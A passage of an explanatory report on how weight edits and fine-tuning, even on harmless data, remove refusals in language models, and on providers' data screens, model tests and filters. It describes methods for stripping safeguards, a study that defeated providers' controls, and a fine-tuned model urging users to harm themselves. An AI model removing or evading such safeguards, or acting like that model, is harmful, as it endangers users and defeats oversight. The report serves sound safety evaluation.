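Someone with the weights can make the suppression permanent. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this costs under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and it requires no harmful answers as training data. Most scores on general tests barely changed, but the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

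The results varied more between models than the paper's title suggests. On 159 harmful requests, the altered 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers about 78 percent of the time with its standard system prompt and 79 percent without it. The altered Llama 2 70B did so 62.9 percent of the time without a system prompt but only 4.4 percent with Meta's safety prompt. Something other than the suppressed direction evidently still made Llama 2 refuse. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof, warn that the result may not apply to larger or proprietary models, and acknowledge that nobody knows what the direction means, which could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

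Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models for its contribution to refusals and, separately, to ordinary answers. They found that about 3 percent of the weights mattered only for refusal. When they removed those weights, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from zero to more than 90 percent, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent.

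The 3 percent figure excludes weights that refusal shares with other tasks, so it understates how much of the network refusal uses. Refusing a request requires understanding it first, and many of the weights involved in that also serve the model's other tasks. Removing the weights that scored highest for refusal, including the shared ones, reduced accuracy to about 35 percent.

If refusal depended on a fixed set of weights, locking them during fine-tuning should protect it. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on small samples from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse afterwards.

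| Share of weights locked, highest safety scores first | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19 percent | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48 percent | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67 percent | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Locking weights helped only in the smallest run. Even with two-thirds of the weights locked, a hundred examples removed nearly all refusals. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning opens new routes around the original mechanism. The absolute figures should be read with some caution, because the team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and in 2023 GPT-4 had scored the same model at only 16.1 percent after a full pass through Alpaca, though on different requests. But the team used the same counting method for every row being compared.

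Because refusal is concentrated in a small part of the model, a targeted edit can remove it cheaply, but developers cannot preserve it by locking that part. A model that refuses every request in a test can still lose this behaviour after a few dollars of editing, and its refusal rate does not measure this risk. Wei and colleagues propose reporting how sparse and separable the safety-critical regions are as a measure of brittleness, alongside attack tests.

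Later studies show that refusal has more parts than the single direction reported in 2024, though still few compared with the thousands of numbers in a model's internal state. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cones of directions, meaning sets in which any positive mixture of a few basic patterns also controls refusal. Some of the directions they found kept working independently when the team interfered with others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability or enough information, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced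 much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, apparently because all the kinds share a common core.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The third explanation starts from how much shorter safety training is than pretraining. Safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place, and that knowledge seems to include which requests are harmful.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked how moral knowledge and refusal developed during the training of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes intermediate versions. The patterns that separate moral from neutral text formed early. Their similarity to the final pretrained version (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was 0.869 after a thousand steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining.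 Instruction tuning lowered it to 0.757, and later stages left it there. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the base model, so post-training had built it largely from scratch. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a consistent example from Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the chat model's own refusal direction made it answer a request about explosives, but suppressing the direction found in the base model had no effect.

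If refusal is a late addition, a model might recognise harm and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this by examining models' internal activity at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, the activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful. A few tokens later, just before the answer, it grouped them by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a similarity of only about 0.1.

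Pushing a model along either direction can make it refuse, so the team needed a way to tell them apart. They asked models whether a request, such as one for help making a cake, could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place. Commenting on the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that "No" is an odd sign of refusal because it answers the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may trigger the wording of a refusal more than a decision to decline, which fits the shallow-alignment account fairly well.

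Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed the internal representation of harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports something similar for three models fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples each. The models complied with 97.0 to 98.5 percent of harmful requests in one test. A simple classifier applied to their internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97 percent of the time.

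The classifier result shows that the information is still present in the altered models, but not that the original mechanism survives, because the researchers trained a new classifier for each model. Such information is also easy to find. Reblitz-Richardson's classifier separated moral from neutral text perfectly at every stage of OLMo-3's training that the study examined, including stages long before the model had learned to refuse. The cake experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's answers instead of only reading its internal state.

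Separate representations of harmfulness and refusal might explain the 2023 finding that training on some kinds of harm removed refusal for kinds left out of the data. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies from one kind of risk to another, while the refusal direction stays much the same. They suggest, but have not directly tested, that fine-tuning acts on the shared refusal signal, so examples of one kind of harm weaken refusal of every kind.

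Refusal and moral judgement are more separate in some models than in others. Suppressing refusal in OLMo-3 lowered accuracy on moral judgements only from 75 to 73 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 75 to about 60 percent, and refusal there seems to draw more broadly on moral content. Reblitz-Richardson's main causal test used 42 pairs of requests and covered only OLMo-3, a weak refuser that declined only about 17 percent of the most severe requests in one set. These results show that the separation exists in some models, but give little evidence of how common it is.

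*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on, when read at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A company that hosts a fine-tuned model could use this signal to stop the answer. *HARC* (2026) describes training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together. But a developer cannot use the harm signal to support a claim that a model refuses dangerous requests, because a model can recognise harm and still comply.

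### Reasoning models

The models in the 2024 studies answered immediately. Newer reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, and refusal can also arise during that step. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a single direction captures refusal less cleanly in these models, and that suppressing that direction noticeably reduces their general ability.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effects of internal activity and written reasoning on refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. Interfering with the model's internal activity reversed refusals in 39 percent of cases when the team kept the written reasoning fixed, 70 percent when they removed it, and 94 percent when the model wrote new reasoning under the same interference. About half of the last effect remained when the team kept the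 new reasoning but stopped interfering. This suggests that written reasoning can help sustain a refusal and can also lead the model to comply after the interference stops.

A form of the shallow pattern seems to survive in some reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that, for some requests, the first sentence of the same R1-trained Llama model's reasoning settled whether it would refuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached its decision more gradually. Reblitz-Richardson found that decision easy to change, though in a very small sample. Reasoning that argued for refusal made the model decline 7 out of 7 harmless requests, and reasoning that excused harmful requests made it comply with 6 out of 10.

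Model refusals are still not durable. Halloran's *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing the refusal direction cut refusals by an average of 74.4 percent in three instruction-tuned models but only 29.3 percent in their reasoning counterparts, which refused less to begin with. Harmful fine-tuning cut refusals by 62.3 and 45.3 percent respectively. The idea that a single direction controls refusal therefore fits reasoning models less well, but further training still weakens their refusals, as OpenAI's own test on gpt-oss showed. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found at least one highly effective way to undo refusal in each of 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had hardened against such tampering.

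## 2024 to 2026: ordinary fine-tuning that weakens refusal by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to draft better contracts or answer customers' questions, and don't think about what it refuses. Benign fine-tuning is training like this, with no harmful data or purpose. The 2023 experiments had shown that even one pass through the Alpaca instructions could weaken refusal. Later studies found anything from a slight gain in safety to a model that answered most harmful requests. The results depend on the training data, the settings, the prompt and how testers measure harm.

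### Medical, legal and financial models

Some of the evidence comes from models that developers had already customised for professional work. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion one. *TRIDENT* (2025) found some of the lowest safety scores among specialised legal and financial models. The legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's question and suggested a way round the law. But a low score alone doesn't show what fine-tuning changed, because the original model may have done badly too.

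Medical training evidently doesn't have to weaken safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that safety consistently improved in one family, UltraMedical, but worsened in three others (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe). For Google's MedGemma, the result depended on the model's size. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label "medical" whether a model has become more or less safe.

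### Which harmless examples do most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples in ordinary datasets that most weaken refusal. They searched Alpaca and Dolly for harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the internal activity they produced in the model or in how they would change its weights. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of these examples and tested it on the 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the share of requests that received a fully harmful answer, averaged over five training runs.

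| Training data | Harmful answers, percent |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0 |
| 100 Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4 |
| 100 Alpaca examples that ask for calculations | 56.3 |
| 100 Alpaca examples that most resemble harmful ones | 71.0 |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6 |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 65.8 |

The hundred most damaging harmless examples weakened refusal at least as much as a hundred harmful ones. Many of them were lists or arithmetic, which is a practical concern because many customers have similar data. A hundred random problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, raised the rate from 0 to 41 percent. Results varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

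He and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first, which fits the shallow-alignment account, is that a model that has learned to begin its answers with "1." is less likely to begin with an apology. The second is that lists and maths push the weights in roughly the same direction as harmful examples do. The evidence for the second is thin. Similarity to harmful examples, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school maths and about −0.04 for random examples. Resemblance also failed to predict harm in one case. Among the school maths problems, those that produced internal activity closest to that produced by harmful examples led to 18.3 percent harmful answers, while the most distant ones led to 47.3 percent.

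In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) selected outliers, meaning harmless examples that would change the model unusually strongly, without comparing them to harmful examples. On the usual five-point scale of harm, Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful requests averaged 1.38 after training on all of Alpaca, 3.47 after training on a hundred outliers, and 3.55 after training on a hundred harmful examples. The team's first selection consisted mostly of examples with very short answers. Training on those also broke refusal, but the model's harmful answers were then only a word or two long and would be of little use.

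The problem also occurs in models that take spoken input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three of them and found that fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings could raise the rate of harmful answers from below 10 percent to as much as 87 percent.

These are worst cases, because the researchers looked for damaging examples. A customer's data might contain many such examples by chance, but the experiments don't show how often that happens.

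In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal weakens because of the content of the training data or because of training itself. They trained a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly twice, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers weakened refusal far less. The training procedure alone therefore explains little of the loss, most of which seems to come from answers unlike those the model would have given.

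### Learning to answer what the model once refused

Suppose a hospital finds that its model won't discuss overdoses with nurses, and trains it on good answers to their questions. The data is harmless, but every example teaches the model to answer questions it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested whether this kind of training also makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests.

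Researchers took 100 harmless requests with harmless answers and made four versions of the set, worded so that Llama-3.1-8B refused more of the requests in each successive version. The answers stayed the same. They then trained a copy of the model on each version and scored its responses to AdvBench from 1 to 5.

| Version of the training requests | Refused before training, percent | Average harm score after training |
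|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 6 | 1.07 |
| Wording 2 | 18 | 1.62 |
| Wording 3 | 49 | 1.72 |
| Wording 4 | 88 | 2.03 |

Training on the requests in their original wording left the score at 1.00. The model became more harmful when the training had to overturn more refusals, although Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

Training a model to answer harmless requests it had refused didn't always make it much less likely to refuse harmful ones. In another experiment, the model initially refused 94 percent of one set of harmless requests and 91 percent of another. It failed to refuse 5 percent of harmful requests after training on the first set and 69 percent after training on the second. The first set had a superficial feature that identified the odd requests, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to make an exception for that feature. The second set had no such feature,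 so the model learned to refuse less in general.

In the main test, fine-tuning three newer models from the Llama and Qwen families on a thousand harmless examples built to contradict their refusals raised the average AdvBench score to between 2.08 and 2.82. Explicitly harmful data raised it above 4.5, while ordinary data, a cleaned version of Alpaca, barely changed it, leaving it between 1.00 and 1.13. Llama Guard classified none of the purpose-built examples as harmful, so a content check would not have revealed the risk.

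Wang and colleagues didn't test real customers' data, and the hospital's examples might have little effect outside medicine. But a customer who fine-tunes a model because it refuses too much has a specific reason to retest it.

### How much better training can avoid

Two groups have argued that careless practice causes much of the damage. Developers often put a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe, in front of every user message. The first group, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that it was a mistake to train a model with the same safety prompt it will have in use, although the usual advice is to keep the prompt the same. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K and tested them on 400 direct harmful requests, chosen from categories where fine-tuning tends to do the most damage.

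| Safety prompt | Llama: harmful answers, percent | Llama: maths accuracy, percent | GPT-3.5: harmful answers, percent | GPT-3.5: maths accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with prompt | 0 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 69.5 |
| In training and in use | 18.1 | 33.5 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Only in use | 1.1 | 30.0 | 4.5 | 72.4 |
| Neither | 11.0 | 33.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 |

Adding the safety prompt only after fine-tuning prevented most of the loss of refusals and kept most of the gain in maths. Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning with the prompt in place teaches the model to answer everything that follows it, so leaving the prompt out preserves the model's original response to it. The method helps only where the deployer controls the prompt.

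Using the safety prompt only after training also reduced harmful answers that extra refusals in the training data did not prevent. Mixing 2,483 refusals into the maths data cut harmful answers to ordinary direct requests to nearly zero. The team then wrote 100 harmful requests that read like maths problems. The model trained and used with the safety prompt answered 12 of them despite the added refusals, while one given the prompt only in use answered 4. The original model, with the prompt, had answered none.

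*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) examined how training settings affect refusal. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was first trained on Dolly, it gave unsafe answers to 16.0 percent of AdvBench requests, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe. A better choice of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data lowered that figure to 4.6 percent and raised the model's MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. Averaging the weights over the course of training reduced unsafe answers to 2.7 percent but made the model slightly less useful. Kim and colleagues think that large, jerky updates push the weights out of the region where the model still refuses. In support, they added random noise to the weights and found that refusal disappeared at a noise level where general usefulness was declining only slowly.

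Better settings helped other models less. They cut unsafe answers from 63.5 to 13.3 percent of the requests for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 49.0 to 18.3 percent for Microsoft's Phi-3. Averaging brought both close to 3 percent or below. Even Llama's 2.7 percent is a rise, since He and colleagues found that the original model failed to refuse only 0.2 percent of the same requests.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They argue that gaining a skill this way inevitably means losing some safety, and they derive theoretical limits on how much of both a model can have. Kim and colleagues' results don't refute this, but they show that much of the loss in earlier experiments was avoidable. A large rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning may therefore be due more to the settings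 than to the task.

Some training may look safe only because the test was easy. Kim and colleagues found almost no unsafe answers after training on Orca, a set of instructions with explanations written by GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on OpenOrca, a closely related set, and got harmful answers to 2.1 percent of AdvBench requests but 36.3 percent of their own 400 requests.

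### Scores that shift with the set-up

Fraser and colleagues doubted that such studies could be compared at all. They trained two small open-weight models on Dolly and on part of Alpaca, five times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model complied with 73 percent of harmful requests, while another trained the same way with a different seed complied with 82 percent. A researcher who trained just one model with a new safety method and one without it could easily mistake a nine-point difference for a benefit of the method.

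The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which became safer, probably because of checks on OpenAI's side.

A deeper problem is that many of these experiments don't produce a model anyone would want. Lyu and colleagues repeated the 2023 Alpaca experiment and found that the training didn't improve the model's ability to follow instructions. Guan and colleagues found that training on all of Alpaca cut Llama's usefulness score from 5.40 to 3.92. After He and colleagues trained a model on maths, it gave harmful answers to 41 percent of AdvBench requests, while its maths accuracy rose by only 2.6 points. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model for longer on the full maths set. In the ordinary chat format, its accuracy rose by 13 points and it gave harmful answers to 0.3 percent of the same requests. The two teams used different judges and prompt formats, but the model that learned more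 maths was plainly not the more dangerous one.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, conclude that researchers should first decide what the training is for, then measure safety in a model that has achieved that goal. Ideally, researchers would compare methods at the same gain in the target skill. In practice, the team trained four models on tasks with checkable answers. For each task, they took the version with the highest accuracy, as a customer probably would, and gave it 1,840 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful.

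| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Science, multiple choice | Reading, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Harm rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in 5. Most of the increases were under three points, much smaller than the earlier studies would suggest. Harm usually rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy kept improving, so a researcher who stopped training early would have measured harm near its peak.

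The two largest figures are mostly false alarms. The Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions had learned to answer with a single letter, and often did so when asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The results also depended on which harmful requests were used. After maths training, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one of the four sets of requests and less safe on another.

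This is the best evidence that researchers have overstated the effect, but it covers only small models and one training method, low-rank adapters. It also doesn't show that a customer's own fine-tuning run will preserve refusal, because several of the models got worse at refusing, and the task didn't make clear in advance which ones would.

### What a refusal test can miss

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a limit on average damage still allows serious damage on some prompts. If the average loss may not exceed 0.1 and a loss of 1 is unacceptable, up to a tenth of the prompts can still reach 1 while the rest don't change. A bank's model may still refuse 98 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning, even though the remaining failures now all concern fraud.

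Narrow training can also change much more than refusal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code in 2025, after which it told users to electrocute themselves and called for the end of humanity in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with bad advice and even with harmless data. A test that counts refusals of harmful requests could miss it, because the users had asked for nothing harmful. It is unclear how much of the effect is specific to bad training data. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent replies, or 5.9 percent, from a model trained on harmless aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.0 percent in an earlier study of bad code. Domingues and colleagues, by contrast, found almost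 no such change in models trained on the same prompts with good answers. They also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, so a deployer can't learn what to look for from one score. The effect also varies across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found no learning schedule that avoided it while teaching the narrow task equally well.

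### What a deployer may say without retesting

A deployer that hasn't retested a customised model can still name the original model and quote the refusal rate its developer published for it, along with the test conditions. It can also say what the new training data contained and which safety prompt is in use. All of this may be true and useful to a buyer.

The original model's refusal rate cannot be reported as the fine-tuned model's. Models have lost refusal even when the data was harmless, the training was brief or a classifier had approved every example, so none of these conditions shows that refusal survived. Good results from another customer's version of the same model are also weak evidence, because a different random seed can move the score by nine points.

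A developer's inability claim may still hold after a customer fine-tunes the model, but only if the developer's tests included further training at least as relevant to the danger as the customer's. A safeguard claim about an outside filter can also still hold, provided the filter still runs and works on the new model's answers. The deployer should check that it works on those answers, since Llama Guard had trouble with single-letter replies.

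An honest statement about refusal would be something like: "We fine-tuned this model on our support tickets. Its developer reported that the original model refused 98 percent of harmful requests. We have not tested whether our version still does."

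## 2023 to 2026: what the sellers of fine-tuning services promised

Companies fine-tune hosted models on the provider's machines, so the provider can try to protect refusals that the customer may not have thought about. OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service in August 2023, and thousands of organisations had used it by April 2024. Sellers' promises about safety ranged from a statement of intent to an unqualified assurance. In most of these promises, the sellers discussed their own checks and said little about how a customer's finished model would behave.

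### The companies' own words

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it wanted to "preserve the default model's safety features through the fine-tuning process". It would automatically screen customers' training data with its Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't mention testing the trained model, so the promise held only if clean data always produced a safe model. The experiments with Alpaca that autumn showed that clean data can produce an unsafe one.

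Anthropic made a stronger promise the following July, when customers of Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock could first fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family. *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) states that Anthropic's technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". OpenAI had described only an aim, whereas Anthropic claimed a result and made no exception for any customer or dataset. The announcement gives an accuracy figure for one fine-tuned version of Haiku, but it doesn't describe the technique or give harmfulness rates before or after training, so readers had to take the safety claim on trust. AWS opened the service to all customers that November, and its announcement, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), promoted performance, offering better "accuracy, quality, and consistency".

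Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, makes a more modest claim that leaves room for failures. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two safeguards, a check on the data and a check on the trained model, intended to "help detect and prevent harmful content".

Google Cloud tells users of its Gemini models that the default model, together with filters they can't change, provides "a general safety net". Fine-tuning replaces the default model, so only the filters carry over intact. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier to harmful output but says they "don't directly influence the model's behavior". A Gemini model that has lost its refusals may therefore still look safe from outside as long as the filters catch its harmful output.

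The wording also mattered for regulation. A Stanford HAI brief describes an argument that a model shouldn't count as high-risk if its guardrails stop it from answering high-risk instructions. The brief objects that six companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon) were selling or planning customisation features that were "fundamentally at odds" with those guardrails. If a regulator exempts a model because it refuses dangerous requests, the exemption should lapse once customers can train the refusal away, unless the provider can show that its other controls give the same protection.

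### Screening the training data

In a data screen, a classifier checks the customer's examples for harmful content before training starts, and the provider rejects the job if any is found. Microsoft screens for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If anything exceeds the severity thresholds, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds.

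Screening supports only the narrow claim that the provider's classifier found nothing seriously harmful in the training data, and the value of that claim depends on the classifier's reliability. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful instructions through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 17 percent of them. A GPT-4 judge flagged them all, so GPT-4 could evidently detect the harm. Yet OpenAI's service, which by the company's account used GPT-4 for screening, had accepted 100 harmful examples in the same study. The company may have given its GPT-4 check looser instructions or set a higher threshold for rejecting data.

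Even a weak classifier could stop many harmful files if one flagged example were enough to reject a file. Ten instructions drawn at random from those hundred would include at least one flagged instruction about 86 percent of the time. But the same rule would also reject honest customers' files. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless example in a thousand (a hypothetical rate), it would reject about 63 percent of clean files containing a thousand examples each.

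Some customers complain of false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer says OpenAI rejected a clean dataset as unsafe, and another objects to having a dataset blocked a month after investing time and money in it. Nobody else in the thread could inspect the data, so these complaints are better evidence of customers' frustration than of how often OpenAI wrongly blocks datasets.

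*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a case that is easier to judge. Ayala's organisation wanted to train a classifier, but Azure's screen rejected the data for violence. The flagged examples were essential to the task. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change its content filters, but that approval didn't cover the training check. Anthropic's showcase for Haiku was a similar task, training the model to spot insults, threats and explicit material in online comments. A threat labelled "threat" is good training data for a moderation model, but a screen that judges the text without considering its purpose will sometimes reject it.

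A screen also cannot detect the risk in ordinary data, such as lists and arithmetic, that happens to weaken refusal, because that data contains no harmful content.

### Mixing in safety examples

A provider can also add its own examples to the customer's file, pairing risky queries with safe answers. In its guidance for developers, Google notes that some such queries are hostile and others well meant.

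The provider can add examples of refusals without judging the customer's intentions, so this helps with accidental damage as well as hostile training. In the earlier experiments, though, some of the damage remained, and the added examples protected best against requests similar to the ones they contained.

Neither OpenAI's 2023 announcement nor Anthropic's 2024 announcement mentions mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. A provider that does this can claim to have reduced the risk, but only testing the fine-tuned model can show how often it still refuses dangerous requests.

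### Testing the model that comes out

OpenAI later filled the gap in its 2023 announcement. According to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company assesses every trained model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, propaganda and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from use and tells the customer which category was responsible. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the trained model, as it does with its base models, and scores the answers in the same four categories it uses to screen data.

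This control comes closest to supporting a refusal-based claim, because the provider tests the weights the customer will use. It can catch damage from harmless data as easily as damage from harmful data. But a pass means only that the model stayed under a threshold, and neither company's page gives the numbers.

Suppose the provider asks 100 harmful questions in a category and blocks the model if more than 5 answers are harmful. A model that gives 5 harmful answers would still pass.

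| Model's true rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 4 percent | 79 percent |
| 5 percent | 62 percent |
| 8 percent | 18 percent |

If the original model gave harmful answers 0.3 percent of the time, a version that gave them 13 times as often would still pass about four times out of five. A pass therefore doesn't prove to a customer that nothing has changed. The table also shows why borderline models can pass one day and fail the next. Fraser and colleagues found that, in practice, the random seed adds to the uncertainty.

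The test can change too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports retraining GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same seed and settings. The first version had passed OpenAI's safety test, but the second failed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. This is only one customer's account, but if it is accurate, anyone reporting a pass should give the date and the version of the test.

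Another limit is that Microsoft's four categories leave out malware and fraud, two of the areas where ordinary training weakened refusal most in 2023. In OpenAI's list, both would presumably fall under "illicit", for which the guide's example is a phrase about shoplifting. A model could get much worse at refusing requests for fraud and still pass that category if its other answers were good enough.

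The test results also give customers little to quote. Microsoft keeps only the final result, whether the model is deployable, and says it doesn't store training data in connection with these tests. OpenAI shows customers the results by category. Neither company's results replace a full refusal test, and OpenAI also advises customers to "conduct your own evaluations."

For Gemini models that can reason before answering, Google Cloud recommends turning this "thinking" off or down to its lowest setting after fine-tuning, because the tuned model learns to do its task without it. This saves money and can improve results on the task. But written reasoning sometimes helps a model maintain a refusal, so a refusal rate measured with thinking on may not hold with it off. Customers should therefore test the model with the settings they will use.

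A standard test also can't detect behaviour that appears only under a condition the testers don't know about, as Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an auditing agent, a language model that can read the training data and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. If the agent finds an odd pattern in the data, it can check whether the two models respond differently to it, then assign the job a level of risk. Unlike a test with fixed questions, the agent can adapt its questions to what it finds, but the audit still depends on the agent noticing what to investigate.

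### Filters, customer checks and suspensions

An output filter reads the finished model's answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It supports a claim that the service has safeguards, but it can't show whether the model itself still refuses, because a customer sees no harmful answer whether the model refuses or the filter blocks its answer.

The filter's protection may also depend on the customer. Microsoft's default filters check both prompts and answers, and the company says all of these policies are configurable. But its thresholds for training are fixed, as Ayala's organisation discovered. A fine-tuned model could therefore pass Microsoft's test and then run behind a weaker filter than the default. Anyone relying on a safeguard claim for such a model needs to know which filter settings are in use.

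Checking customers reduces the number of people who can attempt harmful fine-tuning. During the preview of Haiku fine-tuning, customers had to request access through their Amazon account team or a support ticket. A process like that could support a provider's claim to know who is training its models, if staff verify what applicants tell them. It doesn't prevent an honest customer, such as a hospital, from weakening a model's refusals by accident, and it can't detect a stolen account.

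Suspension comes last because the provider has to notice a problem before it can act. It is still a much stronger power than any developer has over downloaded weights, because the provider holds the fine-tuned model and closing the account also takes the model away. Finding out what went wrong may require old records. In 2023, according to ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance*, OpenAI kept data for up to 30 days to check for abuse, so investigators might no longer have the data if misuse came to light after that. The ability to suspend accounts supports a claim that the provider can limit harm once it finds it, but isn't evidence of how much harm it finds.

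These controls can fail even when providers combine them. In *No, of Course I Can!*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) defeated two providers' controls, with success rates of 57 percent against GPT-4o and 72 percent against Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid a $2,000 bounty for the finding, and Anthropic acknowledged a vulnerability.

### OpenAI closes its service

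In May 2026, OpenAI began to wind down self-serve fine-tuning, the service that made the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo possible. OpenAI's list of planned closures, *Deprecations*, sets out the stages of the shutdown.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
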